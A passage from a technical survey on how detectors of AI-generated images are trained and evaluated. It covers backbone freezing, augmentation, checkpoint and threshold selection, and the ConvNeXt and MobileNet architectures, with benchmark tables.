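| AI-generated (y = 1) | −ln(0.881) = 0.127 | 0.75 | 0.095 | 0.75 × (0.881 − 1) = −0.089 |
| Human-made (y = 0) | −ln(0.119) = 2.127 | 1.5 | 3.190 | 1.5 × 0.881 = 1.321 |

The slope, w × (s − y), is the rate at which the loss changes as z rises. If the image is AI-generated, the network is already nearly right, so training raises z only slightly. If the image is human-made, training lowers z, and the slope is about fifteen times as steep.

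To change z, the training program works backwards through the network and calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss. The slope for a weight in the head is the slope for z times the backbone output that the weight multiplies. If that output is 0.4 and the image is human-made, the weight's slope is 1.321 × 0.4 = 0.528. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.001, the simplest training rule lowers the weight by 0.000528. Most developers use Adam or a variant of it, which adjusts the step size for each weight. They also average the slopes over a batch of images, often 64, before each update. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

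The class weights also affect what a score of 0.5 means. If a type of picture makes up 1% of each class, the training set has 700 AI-generated examples of it and 350 human-made ones, so the unweighted loss is lowest when the detector gives this type a score of 0.67. The weights lower the best score to 0.5, as it should be for a picture that gives no evidence either way.

### Frozen backbone or fine-tuning

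If the developer freezes the backbone, training changes only the head. In a ResNet-50 detector, the head has 2,048 weights and one constant, while fine-tuning the whole network changes about 23.5 million parameters.

Freezing the backbone takes much less computation than fine-tuning it. Thakur and colleagues ran each image through the backbone once and trained the head on the saved outputs. Fine-tuning runs every image forwards and backwards through the whole network in every epoch. Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, needed around 42 hours on one graphics card to fine-tune a ResNet-50 on 720,000 images. *SSAFE* (2026) also points out that training a single linear layer on a frozen backbone is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

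The disadvantage is that the head can only use what the backbone passes on. Suppose two copies of a photograph differ only by a faint checkerboard. If the backbone produces the same 2,048 numbers for both, no head can tell them apart. An ImageNet backbone may well produce nearly the same numbers. ResNet-50, for example, reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 56 × 56 grid in its first few steps and averages a 7 × 7 grid at the end. Some filters could respond to the checkerboard before the grid shrinks, but they help little in naming dog breeds, so pretraining may not keep them. Fine-tuning the backbone can change which patterns its filters respond to.

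The frozen ResNet-50 in the AI-art study still retained enough useful information to reach a balanced accuracy of 96.4% on new images from the two generators it was trained on, though it may have relied partly on style and composition.

The choice of pretraining matters too. UnivFD (2023) puts a simple classifier on a frozen CLIP backbone, and *Reading, Not Adapting* (2026) credits it with early evidence that such features carry over to other generators. Gushchin and colleagues retrained UnivFD and DMID, the ResNet-50 detector of Corvi and colleagues, on their own data. DMID had the higher AUC on unprocessed test images, 0.985 against 0.928. UnivFD had the higher AUC, about 0.76 against 0.63, on a harder set that the team had also blurred, compressed or otherwise altered. The ResNet-50 may have learned finer traces that the processing removed, but the two detectors differ in more than whether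 the backbone was frozen.

Fine-tuning can also fit the backbone too closely to the training generators, so developers often compromise by changing it only a little. Gushchin and colleagues describe a 2026 competition in which one entry combined several networks. The team set the backbone's learning rate to a twentieth of the head's in one network, and trained only the backbone's last two layers and its internal normalisation settings in another. A third option, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them.

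Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, tested LoRA fine-tuning on DINOv3, a large transformer pretrained on unlabelled images. Brief fine-tuning, lasting less than one pass through the data, worked better on other generators than either keeping the backbone frozen or fine-tuning for a full pass.

### Augmentation and the length of training

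Augmentation means randomly altering the training images, for instance by blurring, cropping or compressing them. The labels stay the same, so the network has to rely on features that survive the alterations. Developers must alter real and generated images in the same way, or the network can learn to tell them apart by the alterations.

Pellegrini and colleagues compared three sets of alterations. The first combined strong distortions, such as heavy blur and colour changes, with one round of JPEG compression. The others used milder distortions with either one round of JPEG or up to three. These are the average AUCs on the next four generators:

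| Backbone | Strong, one JPEG | Mild, one JPEG | Mild, up to three JPEGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.888 | 0.897 | 0.902 |
| ResNet-50 (CLIP pretraining) | 0.851 | 0.900 | 0.928 |
| DINOv2 | 0.946 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

The third set succeeded partly because it was modelled on the processing that the benchmark applies to its test images. Developers should therefore imitate the processing they expect images to go through in use.

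Training on more altered copies of each image also improved detection. With the strong distortions, ResNet-50's AUC rose from 0.759 with one copy per image to 0.851 with four and 0.917 with sixteen. Training for four epochs on four copies of each image gave 0.918, so repeating the same copies worked as well as making new ones. The large transformers levelled off sooner than the two convolutional networks, which were still improving at the end.

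### Choosing a checkpoint and a threshold

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training. Later checkpoints fit the training images better but may do worse on new ones, so the developer scores each on the validation set and keeps the best. Thakur and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest balanced accuracy.

Validation images from the training generators can't show whether a checkpoint works on other generators. Giakoumoglou and colleagues instead chose their checkpoint using Chameleon, a separately collected set of real and generated images, and got better results on unseen generators than with validation images from the training source. Chameleon could then no longer serve as an independent test, because choosing a checkpoint on the test images can inflate its score. *Look Closer* (2026) reports a training run that scored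 71.29 on Chameleon with the checkpoint that did best there, but 68.03 with the checkpoint saved as the best during training.

The last step is choosing the threshold. Thakur and colleagues tried 99 values from 0.01 to 0.99 on the validation set and used the one with the highest balanced accuracy in all later tests. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.50 for CLIP to 0.58 for EfficientNet-B0. A threshold that works on the validation images can fail on others. In Gushchin and colleagues' tests, the detector DMID had an AUC of about 0.92 on images from one version of the generator FLUX.1 but caught only 35% of them at a threshold of 0.5.

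### The experiment that set the pattern

Much of this procedure goes back to an experiment from the GAN era. Earlier studies had mostly found that a detector trained on one generator did badly on others. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that an ordinary classifier could do much better.

ProGAN was the only generator in the training data. The team used 20 copies of it, each trained on one category of photograph, such as aeroplanes, cats or sofas. They combined 18,000 generated images from each copy with 18,000 real photographs from the same category, for a total of 720,000 images. They cropped and resized the real photographs as ProGAN's developers had done.

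They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using random 224 × 224 crops, mirror images and batches of 64. The learning rate began at 0.0001 and fell tenfold whenever validation accuracy went five epochs without improving. Training ended when the learning rate reached 0.000001.

The team trained several versions of the detector with different augmentation. Blur ranged from none to strong, and JPEG quality from 30 to 100. In one version, each image had a 50% chance of being blurred and, separately, a 50% chance of being compressed. In another, each chance was 10%.

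They tested every version on 11 kinds of generator, including ProGAN, and measured average precision. To calculate it, one ranks the images from highest to lowest score, notes at each AI-generated image what share of the images up to and including that one are AI-generated, and averages those shares. With equal numbers of real and AI-generated images, guessing gives about 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

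| Generator | What it does | No blur or JPEG | Blur | JPEG | Both, 50% | Both, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | Makes images by category | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| StyleGAN | Makes images by category | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| BigGAN | Makes images in 1,000 categories | 72.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| CycleGAN | Changes style or objects | 84.0 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
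| StarGAN | Changes facial features | 100 | 100 | 91.8 | 95.4 | 98.2 |
| GauGAN | Turns labelled layouts into scenes | 67.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 89.5 |
| CRN | Turns labelled layouts into street scenes | 93.5 | 66.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| IMLE | Turns labelled layouts into street scenes | 90.3 | 66.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| SITD | Brightens dark photographs | 96.2 | 99.6 | 88.7 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
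| SAN | Enlarges photographs | 93.6 | 53.7 | 78.1 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepFake | Swaps faces | 98.2 | 95.1 | 88.1 | 66.3 | 89.0 |
| Average | | 90.1 | 84.4 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

Even when trained without blur or JPEG compression, the detector did well on most generators it had never seen. Augmentation changed the average only modestly but had large effects on individual generators. Applying blur and JPEG compression, each with 50% probability, raised the score on GauGAN images from 67.0% to 98.1% and lowered it on DeepFake images from 98.2% to 66.3%. The test images were neither blurred nor compressed, so augmentation must have changed which traces the network learned, perhaps steering it away from fine traces specific to ProGAN. The results on SAN fit this explanation, because SAN only adds fine detail to an existing photograph, and blurring the training images removes that kind of evidence.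 Wang and colleagues found no clear reason for the drop on DeepFake.

Augmentation helped more consistently when the test images were blurred or compressed. The detector trained without augmentation got worse on every generator, and the one trained with both blurring and compression was usually the best or close to it.

Variety in the training images mattered more than their number. With both alterations at 50%, the average rose from 81.3% with two categories to 85.4% with four, 87.9% with eight and 91.4% with sixteen, then levelled off at 90.8% with all twenty. A version trained on 72,000 images from all twenty categories averaged 87.8%, compared with 81.3% for the two-category version, which had the same number of images.

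Average precision does not depend on the threshold, so these scores overstate how ready the detector was for use. With both alterations at 10%, its accuracy on BigGAN was 70.2% at the original threshold and 81.1% at the best possible one. On StyleGAN faces and real faces from a website, its accuracy was 83.6% on crops but 74.9% when the team shrank the images first.

### What the reproduction confirmed and qualified

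Frank and Holz rewrote the experiment from scratch and confirmed its two main findings, that augmentation and variety both generally help a detector recognise images from other generators. Their JPEG-only version averaged 93.2%, compared with 93.0% in the original.

Some of the individual scores were much less stable. Their blur-only version scored 83.9% on SAN, where the original had scored 53.7%. They also misread one instruction and applied blur and JPEG either together or not at all, which raised the DeepFake score to 93.7%. It fell to 73.0% after they corrected this. Three runs of the corrected version ranged from 84.8% to 90.7% on SITD and from 72.6% to 78.3% on SAN. The test sets for these two are small, with 360 and 440 images, so differences of a few points on them mean little.

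The reproduction also showed that using more categories helped only with augmentation. Without blur or JPEG augmentation, the average was 90.4% with two categories and 89.7% with twenty. JPEG augmentation also raised the average for VGG-11, an older convolutional network, from 82.9% to 93.1%.

How well a detector performs depends heavily on which generator made its training images. Frank and Holz trained detectors on images of cats and horses from either ProGAN or the newer StyleGAN2. Without blur or JPEG compression, the ProGAN detector averaged 86.4% and the StyleGAN2 detector 76.2%. Blur was the only alteration that improved the StyleGAN2 average, raising it to 80.6%. Frank and Holz suggested that ProGAN had more in common with the other generators in the test, most of which were of a similar age, and warned that developers might have to keep updating their training data.

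Ding and colleagues tested the original 2020 detector, a ResNet-50 trained on ProGAN images, on images from 26 generators, all from 2025 or 2026. It caught 9.4% of the AI-generated images, and its accuracy was 52.8%, close to guessing. The ResNet-50 design was still useful once retrained. After training on 12,660 real and generated images from the new collection, it reached 84.8% accuracy on the rest, compared with 78.5% for UnivFD after the same retraining. All 26 generators were now in the training data, however, so these results don't show how well either detector would handle a new generator.

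## ConvNeXt detectors: how the network works and how well it does

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that several detector developers have used in place of ResNet-50. By then, transformers had overtaken convolutional networks at classifying photographs, but it was unclear how much of their lead came from relating image patches to one another and how much from newer training methods and smaller design choices. To find out, Liu, Mao and colleagues rebuilt a ResNet-50 one step at a time in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022). They copied choices from Swin, a transformer that relates patches only within small windows, but kept every layer convolutional. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after each step.

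| Step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1% |
| Longer training with newer methods | 78.8% |
| More of the layers placed in the third of four stages | 79.4% |
| First layer cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches | 79.5% |
| Depthwise convolutions and more channels | 80.5% |
| Each block widens in the middle | 80.6% |
| Depthwise convolution moved to the start of the block | 79.9% |
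| 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% |
| One non-linear function per block, of a newer type | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation steps, of a simpler type | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the grid | 82.0% |

The Swin transformer of the same size scored 81.3%. Of the total gain of 5.9 points, 2.7 came from better training, before the team changed the network. When a ConvNeXt detector beats an older ResNet detector, part of its lead may therefore come from how its developers trained it.

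### One block, step by step

A ConvNeXt block takes in a grid of numbers and returns a grid of the same size. In the first stage of ConvNeXt-Base, each position in the grid holds 128 numbers, one per channel.

The block begins with a 7 × 7 depthwise convolution, which applies a separate filter to each of the 128 channels. It combines neighbouring positions without mixing the channels, whereas an ordinary filter covers all 128. Layer normalisation then takes the 128 numbers at each position, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the values in a steady range. Finally, it multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift.

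Next, a 1 × 1 convolution expands the 128 numbers to 512. Each of the 512 is a weighted sum of the 128 at the same position, so this step mixes channels without using neighbouring positions. A function called GELU then multiplies each number by the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it. A value of 2 becomes 1.95, and −1 becomes −0.16. Older networks would have replaced the −1 with 0. A second 1 × 1 convolution reduces the 512 numbers back to 128.

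Finally, the skip connection adds the block's input, x, to the result of all these steps, F(x):

output = x + γ × F(x)

Each channel has its own learned factor γ, which starts at 0.000001, so an untrained block passes its input on almost unchanged. In a detector, a faint pattern can therefore reach later blocks in the same stage even if the filters in between don't respond to it.

| Step | Calculation | Parameters |
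|---|---|---|
| Depthwise convolution | 7 × 7 × 128 + 128 | 6,400 |
| Layer normalisation | 2 × 128 | 256 |
| Expansion | 128 × 512 + 512 | 66,048 |
| GELU | none | 0 |
| Projection | 512 × 128 + 128 | 65,664 |
| Factor γ | 128 | 128 |
| Total | | 138,496 |

An ordinary 7 × 7 convolution from 128 channels to 128 channels would need 7 × 7 × 128 × 128 = 802,816 weights, nearly six times as many as the whole block. Depthwise filters, which MobileNet networks also use, keep the number of weights low enough to make the large filter size practical. In the first stage, each position represents 4 × 4 pixels, so one 7 × 7 filter covers 28 × 28 pixels of the image, enough to include at least one full repeat of the 8-pixel and 16-pixel patterns that many decoders leave.

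ConvNeXt-Base has 36 of these blocks in four stages of 3, 3, 27 and 3. As *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) describes, a layer between stages halves the grid's width and height and doubles the number of channels. A 224 × 224 image becomes a 56 × 56 grid, then 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. The third stage, which has three-quarters of the blocks, works on the 14 × 14 grid, where each position corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels. The network has 89 million parameters and needs 15.4 billion arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per image. ConvNeXt-Tiny, the smallest version that Liu and colleagues built, has 29 million parameters and needs 4.5 billion operations.

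### The first layer and fine traces

ConvNeXt's first layer uses 4 × 4 filters that move four pixels at a time, so the patches they cover don't overlap. On ImageNet, this design raised accuracy only from 79.4% to 79.5%. It could matter more for detection, because many of the traces that generators leave are small differences between neighbouring pixels.

The first layer can preserve these traces, since ConvNeXt-Base turns the 48 numbers in each patch (4 × 4 pixels in three colours) into 128, which is more than enough to keep all the information. For example, a 4 × 4 filter with weights of 1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern gives 16 × 2 = 32 on a matching faint checkerboard of plus and minus 2 levels, and 0 on smooth shading. But one in four pairs of side-by-side pixels lies across the border between two patches, and no filter in the first layer covers both pixels. Later layers can compare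 the two patches only through the first layer's outputs.

There is good evidence from ResNet-50 that early shrinking hurts a detector. Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021), in *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?*, took the ResNet-50 detector of Wang and colleagues, trained on ProGAN, and removed the downsampling from its first layer. They borrowed the idea from a network for finding messages hidden in images, another task that depends on tiny pixel differences. These are some of their results on images of 256 × 256 pixels:

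| Test images | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, no early downsampling | Recall at 5% false positives, standard | Recall at 5% false positives, no early downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 99.3% | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| StyleGAN2 | 71.5% | 92.2% | 69.0% | 88.8% |
| BigGAN | 59.2% | 93.5% | 45.2% | 92.0% |
| CycleGAN | 77.4% | 90.3% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| GauGAN | 82.5% | 93.6% | 86.3% | 93.5% |

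Across all twelve test sets, mean accuracy rose from 80.7% to 94.4%. It fell slightly on ProGAN, the only generator in the training data, so the change helped the detector transfer to other generators. Part of the gain on CycleGAN came from scores that better suited the 0.5 threshold, since recall at a fixed false positive rate hardly changed. On BigGAN, the separation between real and generated images did improve. The modified network needs about four times as many operations, because its first layer doesn't halve the grid and every later grid is therefore twice as wide and twice as high.

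Rahman, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested a milder version of this change in *ArtiFact*. They kept ConvNeXt-Large's pretrained weights but made its first layer move two pixels at a time instead of four, so that neighbouring patches overlapped. Balanced accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.3% with ordinary real-or-generated labels, and by 2.4 and 2.6 points in two versions trained with more detailed labels.

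The gains are smaller than those for ResNet-50, but Rahman and colleagues had resized all their images to 200 × 200 pixels and compressed them as JPEGs, which would have removed many fine traces. They also didn't compare the altered network with one that kept the original first layer but used as much computation, so the extra computation may explain some of the improvement. Labeling the training images by generator, instead of just as "generated", helped more than changing the first layer, raising balanced accuracy from 78.2% to 83.1%. It is still unknown how well ConvNeXt would do on uncompressed images without any early downsampling.

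### AttentionConvNeXt and AI-ArtBench

In *ArtBrain*, Rammuni Silva, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) present AttentionConvNeXt, a ConvNeXt-based detector designed for artworks. They also assembled AI-ArtBench, which Thakur and colleagues later used. The human artworks in AI-ArtBench come from an existing dataset, ArtBench. Latent Diffusion made 62,092 of the generated images and Stable Diffusion 2.1 made 62,923, from prompts consisting only of "A painting in" followed by one of ten art styles.

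AttentionConvNeXt stacks channels from an early, a middle and a late part of ConvNeXt. The early and middle parts keep their ImageNet weights, while the late part is trained. A small module then averages each channel to one number, passes these averages through two layers, and produces a weight between 0 and 1 for every channel. Multiplying the channels by these weights strengthens the useful ones relative to the rest. This "attention" doesn't relate patches to one another as a transformer does. The design gives the final classifier direct access to early channels, where fine texture is more likely to have survived.

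The network had to name both the style and the source of each image, which makes 30 classes. Its overall accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 83.5% for MobileNetV2, a much smaller network. Rammuni Silva and colleagues also measured what each ingredient contributed:

| Network | Accuracy on 30 classes |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt without pretraining | 77.2% |
| ConvNeXt with ImageNet pretraining | 84.5% |
| AttentionConvNeXt with ImageNet pretraining | 86.9% |

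Pretraining added 7.3 points and the new module added 2.4, but nearly all the remaining errors were confusions between art styles. When the team scored only whether the source was correctly identified (human, Latent Diffusion or Stable Diffusion), AttentionConvNeXt and MobileNetV2 both reached 99.97%. The collection is evidently too easy to show whether ConvNeXt is the better detector; even the frozen ResNet-50 of Thakur and colleagues did well on it.

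Image size may be part of the reason the sources are so easy to tell apart. The Stable Diffusion images are 768 × 768 pixels and the human artworks 256 × 256, so shrinking them to a common size could leave traces in the Stable Diffusion images. But the Latent Diffusion images are also 256 × 256 and were just as easy to identify, so there must be other reasons. Rammuni Silva and colleagues point out that most of the human works are scans, while the generated ones were digital from the start and look crisper. They also used the test images to choose the final checkpoint, but this can't have inflated the source score much because it was already so close to 100%.

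In a separate trial, 50 people judged 25 human and 25 Stable Diffusion artworks from the test set and got 53.8% right on average, while the network got 49 of the 50 right. But large changes in contrast changed the network's classification of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and so did photographing the painting on a laptop screen with a phone. This was only one picture, but it suggests that the near-perfect score depends on the test images being prepared in the same way as the training images.

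### ConvNeXt against other backbones

A fairer comparison trains several backbones on the same, harder images. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) did this with Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of 759 real and 1,191 fake images that circulated on social media in 2024. Some of the fakes are photographs altered with ordinary editing software. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Base and the transformer ViT-B/32, starting each from random weights, ImageNet pretraining or CLIP pretraining. They tried six combinations of learning rate and schedule for each. The first three columns of figures below give the best validation accuracy, and the last two are for the version of each backbone that the researchers chose for the final test.

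| Backbone | No pretraining | ImageNet | CLIP | Test accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 79% | 22 ms |
| ViT-B/32 | 69.2% | 82.1% | 83.8% | 81% | 16 ms |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 65.8% | 80.3% | 84.6% | 81% | 44 ms |

ConvNeXt-Base tied with the transformer and beat ResNet-50 by two points on the test set, but took twice as long to run. With 789 test images, two points is about 16 images, too few to rank the networks with any confidence. The validation set had fewer than 120 images, and ConvNeXt's lead over the transformer there was a single image. ConvNeXt-Base also had an AUC of 0.89, slightly above the other two, and could catch more than 30% of the fakes without flagging any real image.

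Pretraining mattered far more than the choice between these networks. Without it, ConvNeXt-Base barely beat the 61% that always answering "fake" would score, presumably because 1,161 images are too few to train 88 million parameters from scratch. ResNet-50 reached 79.5% without pretraining in one run, but the other five runs scored between 64.1% and 70.9%.

The training settings mattered just as much. With CLIP pretraining, ConvNeXt-Base scored from 60.7% to 84.6% depending on the learning rate and its schedule. A simple detector with a CLIP backbone had scored 63% on the same images in an earlier test, and Castaneda and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over it to better tuning. A comparison between a carefully tuned ConvNeXt and a ResNet with default settings can easily favour ConvNeXt for reasons unrelated to its design.

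Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, compared backbones on much more data. They collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, paired them with as many real images, and fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Small and a small transformer by the same procedure. The two performed about equally well, both on this data and when trained on GenImage or on the ProGAN images of Wang and colleagues. Freezing the backbone made both worse.

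Changing the training data, however, had a large effect. Park and Owens trained the same transformer on RED140, an older collection of about 140,000 generated images from 140 generators. Its mean accuracy over six test sets was 63.9%, compared with 92.3% after training on their own collection. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the gap, because results also improved when they held the number of training images at 100,000 and drew them from more generators, levelling off at about 1,000 generators. They ran these experiments on the transformer, but ConvNeXt would probably benefit in much the same way, since it matched the transformer on all three training sets.

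In *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025) found limits to what pretraining can do as the data become more varied. They compared a network trained end to end with a classifier on a frozen CLIP backbone. Both became less accurate as the team added generators, but the end-to-end network kept real and generated images further apart. The team probably measured something different from Park and Owens, whose results the drop seems to contradict. Qin and colleagues appear to have tested on the same mixture of generators that they trained on, so the task became harder with each addition, whereas Park and Owens tested on generators missing from the training data.

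These studies don't isolate the effect of ConvNeXt's design. In Park and Owens's comparison, ConvNeXt tied with a transformer, but ConvNeXt was pretrained only on ImageNet, while the transformer also had CLIP pretraining, which could have made up for a weaker design. Thakur and colleagues trained detectors with five frozen backbones on the same artworks, and the ConvNeXt-Base detector did worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on the generators it was trained on. However, the five backbones differed widely in size and pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate design either.

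Two detectors with the same ConvNeXt backbone may have little in common. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) uses versions of ConvNeXt-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Base that were trained to imitate a 7-billion-parameter transformer, which was itself trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Their layers are arranged like those in Liu and colleagues' networks, but their filters were learned in a very different way. Measuring the effect of the design itself would require giving ConvNeXt and a ResNet of similar size the same pretraining, tuning both equally well, and training them on a collection as varied as Park and Owens's.

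## MobileNet detectors: accuracy against size and speed

ConvNeXt-Base needs 15.4 billion operations per image, which is a lot for a phone and expensive for a platform that checks every upload. *LAID* (Chivaran and Ni, 2025) cites estimates that between 1.8 and 14 billion images circulate on the major social media platforms each day. MobileNets are convolutional networks that Google researchers designed for phones. One of them, MobileNetV3-Small, needs about 275 times fewer operations than ConvNeXt-Base.

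### Splitting a convolution in two

An ordinary convolution combines values from neighbouring positions and mixes channels in a single step. In a layer with 3 × 3 filters, 128 input channels and 128 output channels, each output number is a sum of 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 products. Each position has 128 outputs, so the layer needs 147,456 multiplications per position.

Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, replaced most such layers with depthwise separable convolutions, which do the two jobs one after the other. A depthwise step, like the one in a ConvNeXt block, applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel and needs 9 × 128 = 1,152 multiplications. A 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels, which takes 128 × 128 = 16,384. The total is 17,536, or 8.4 times fewer than before. For K × K filters, M channels in and N channels out, the ratio of the new cost to the old one is

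(K²M + MN) / (K²MN) = 1/N + 1/K²

In this example, the ratio is 1/128 + 1/9 = 0.119. With many channels, the first term is close to zero, so the reduction in computation for 3 × 3 filters can approach a factor of nine but never reach it.

The separable layer is less flexible than an ordinary one. An ordinary layer can use a different 3 × 3 filter for every pair of input and output channels, 16,384 in all, while the separable layer has 128. On ImageNet, this lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. The first MobileNet scored 70.6% with 569 million operations and 4.2 million parameters, while the same network with ordinary convolutions scored 71.7% with 4,866 million operations and 29.3 million parameters. The 1 × 1 steps took up 95% of MobileNet's computation.

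A developer can reduce the network's computation further by using fewer channels or smaller images. Halving the channels cut computation to about a quarter and lowered ImageNet accuracy to 63.7%. Reducing the input width from 224 to 128 pixels cut computation to a third and lowered accuracy to 64.4%. Using smaller images is probably riskier for a detector, because shrinking an image removes fine traces left by the generator.

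Howard and colleagues count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, but others count them as two, so published operation counts are not always comparable. *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures* (2026) lists 8.9 billion operations for ConvNeXt-Tiny, about twice the 4.5 billion its designers gave. The MobileNet figures below count the pair as one operation.

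### Inside MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3

The second version, from Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *MobileNetV2*, uses a block called an inverted residual. It takes in a narrow grid, widens it sixfold, filters it and narrows it again. With 64 channels, the steps are as follows:

| Step | Channels | Multiplications per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 convolution | 64 to 384 | 24,576 |
| 3 × 3 depthwise convolution | 384 | 3,456 |
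| 1 × 1 convolution | 384 to 64 | 24,576 |
| Total | | 52,608 |

A skip connection then adds the block's input to its output. The block is called "inverted" because ResNet-50's blocks are wide at the ends and narrow in the middle. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution across 384 channels would need 25 times as many multiplications as this whole block.

After each of the first two steps, ReLU6 turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 6 into 6. The last step omits it because it would destroy information in a narrow layer. If a channel held −3 for one image and −1 for another, both would become 0, and later layers could not tell them apart. In a wide layer, the network can keep the same value in two channels with opposite signs, so that one of them survives. Sandler and colleagues found that, on ordinary photographs, a non-linear function at the narrow end lowered accuracy by several per cent.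 A detector that depends on faint differences would presumably lose at least as much.

*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) describes the third version of MobileNet. Its designers used an automated search that scored candidate networks on accuracy and on running time on a phone. They then trimmed the result layer by layer, keeping at each step the change with the best trade-off between accuracy and running time. Many of the blocks also have a squeeze-and-excite module, which weights the channels much as the "attention" module in AttentionConvNeXt does.

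The deeper layers use a new non-linear function:

h-swish(x) = x × ReLU6(x + 3) / 6

The hard-swish function approximates swish, a smoother function that phones are slow to compute. It gives 0.67 for an input of 1, −0.33 for −1, and 0 for anything below −3.

The designers also made both ends of the network faster. They moved one of the last 1 × 1 convolutions to after the final averaging, so that it runs once instead of at 49 positions of a 7 × 7 grid. This saved 7 milliseconds, or 11% of the running time. Cutting the first layer from 32 filters to 16 saved another 2 milliseconds without lowering ImageNet accuracy.

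These savings could affect a detector differently. MobileNetV3-Small's first-layer filters are 3 × 3 and move two pixels at a time, so every pair of neighbouring pixels falls under at least one of them, which isn't true of ConvNeXt's 4 × 4 patches. But after the first block, a 224 × 224 picture has already become a 56 × 56 grid with 16 channels. That is 50,176 numbers, a third as many as in the picture, whereas ConvNeXt-Base has 401,408 at the same grid size. MobileNetV3-Small therefore has to discard much of the fine detail early.

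The newer MobileNetV4 isn't clearly better than MobileNetV3 at this size. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) compared MobileNetV3-Small with the small convolutional version of MobileNetV4 on three ordinary classification tasks. With pretraining, MobileNetV3-Small scored 0.2 to 1.0 points higher.

### Twelve small detectors on the same images

LAID, a benchmark by Chivaran and Ni, is the widest comparison of small networks as detectors. They considered only networks with fewer than 10 million parameters or fewer than 1 billion operations (1 GFLOP) per image. They ranked these by a score weighted half on ImageNet accuracy and a quarter each on low computation and small size, then took the best version of each of the top ten designs. As baselines, they added two existing detectors, SpottingDiffusion and a custom network by Lađević and colleagues, each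 of which exceeds one of the two limits.

The images came from GenImage, with equal numbers of real and generated pictures for each of its eight generators: two versions of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, ADM, GLIDE, Wukong, VQDM and BigGAN. Chivaran and Ni used 100,000 images for training, 16,000 for validation and 16,000 for testing, all resized to 256 × 256 pixels. They trained each network twice, once on the pixels and once on a plot of the image's Fourier spectrum. The table is ordered by accuracy on pixels. The baselines' parameter counts and SpottingDiffusion's GFLOPs are partly calculated from the accuracy-per-cost ratios in LAID.

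| Network | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs | Accuracy, pixels | Accuracy, spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet | 2.2 | 0.10 | 78.11% | 50.36% |
| ShuffleNet | 1.4 | 0.04 | 92.40% | 99.44% |
| SqueezeNet | 1.2 | 0.35 | 92.47% | 99.37% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.5 | 0.06 | 95.19% | 99.67% |
| EdgeNeXt | 1.3 | 0.26 | 95.64% | 99.77% |
| MobileViTV2 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 97.01% | 99.50% |
| MobileViT | 1.3 | 0.40 | 97.17% | 99.89% |
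| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 97.86% | 99.55% |
| RegNet | 4.3 | 0.40 | 97.98% | 99.89% |
| SpottingDiffusion | 23 | 0.45 | 98.74% | 99.61% |
| FastViT | 3.6 | 0.70 | 98.87% | 99.91% |
| Lađević and colleagues | 4.9 | 13.46 | 99.22% | 99.79% |

MobileNetV3-Small used a fifth of MobileNetV2's computation but made more than twice as many mistakes on pixels, about 770 in 16,000 images against 340. Both are smaller as detectors than the sizes listed in the table, which include a head for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With two outputs instead, MobileNetV3-Small has about 1.5 million parameters and MobileNetV2 about 2.2 million. MnasNet probably failed more because of its training than its size, since MobileNetV3-Large started from a MnasNet design.

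Size and computation predicted accuracy only loosely. Chivaran and Ni fitted straight lines to the pixel results, leaving out MnasNet and the baselines. They reported R² values (the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for) of 0.27 for parameters and 0.33 for operations. Refitting the same nine rows of the table gives 0.43 and 0.46. Nine networks within such a narrow range of sizes can't establish how closely accuracy depends on size or computation, but individual pairs show that design matters a lot. MobileNetV3-Small beat SqueezeNet with a sixth of the computation, and MobileViT beat SqueezeNet by almost five points at nearly the same size.

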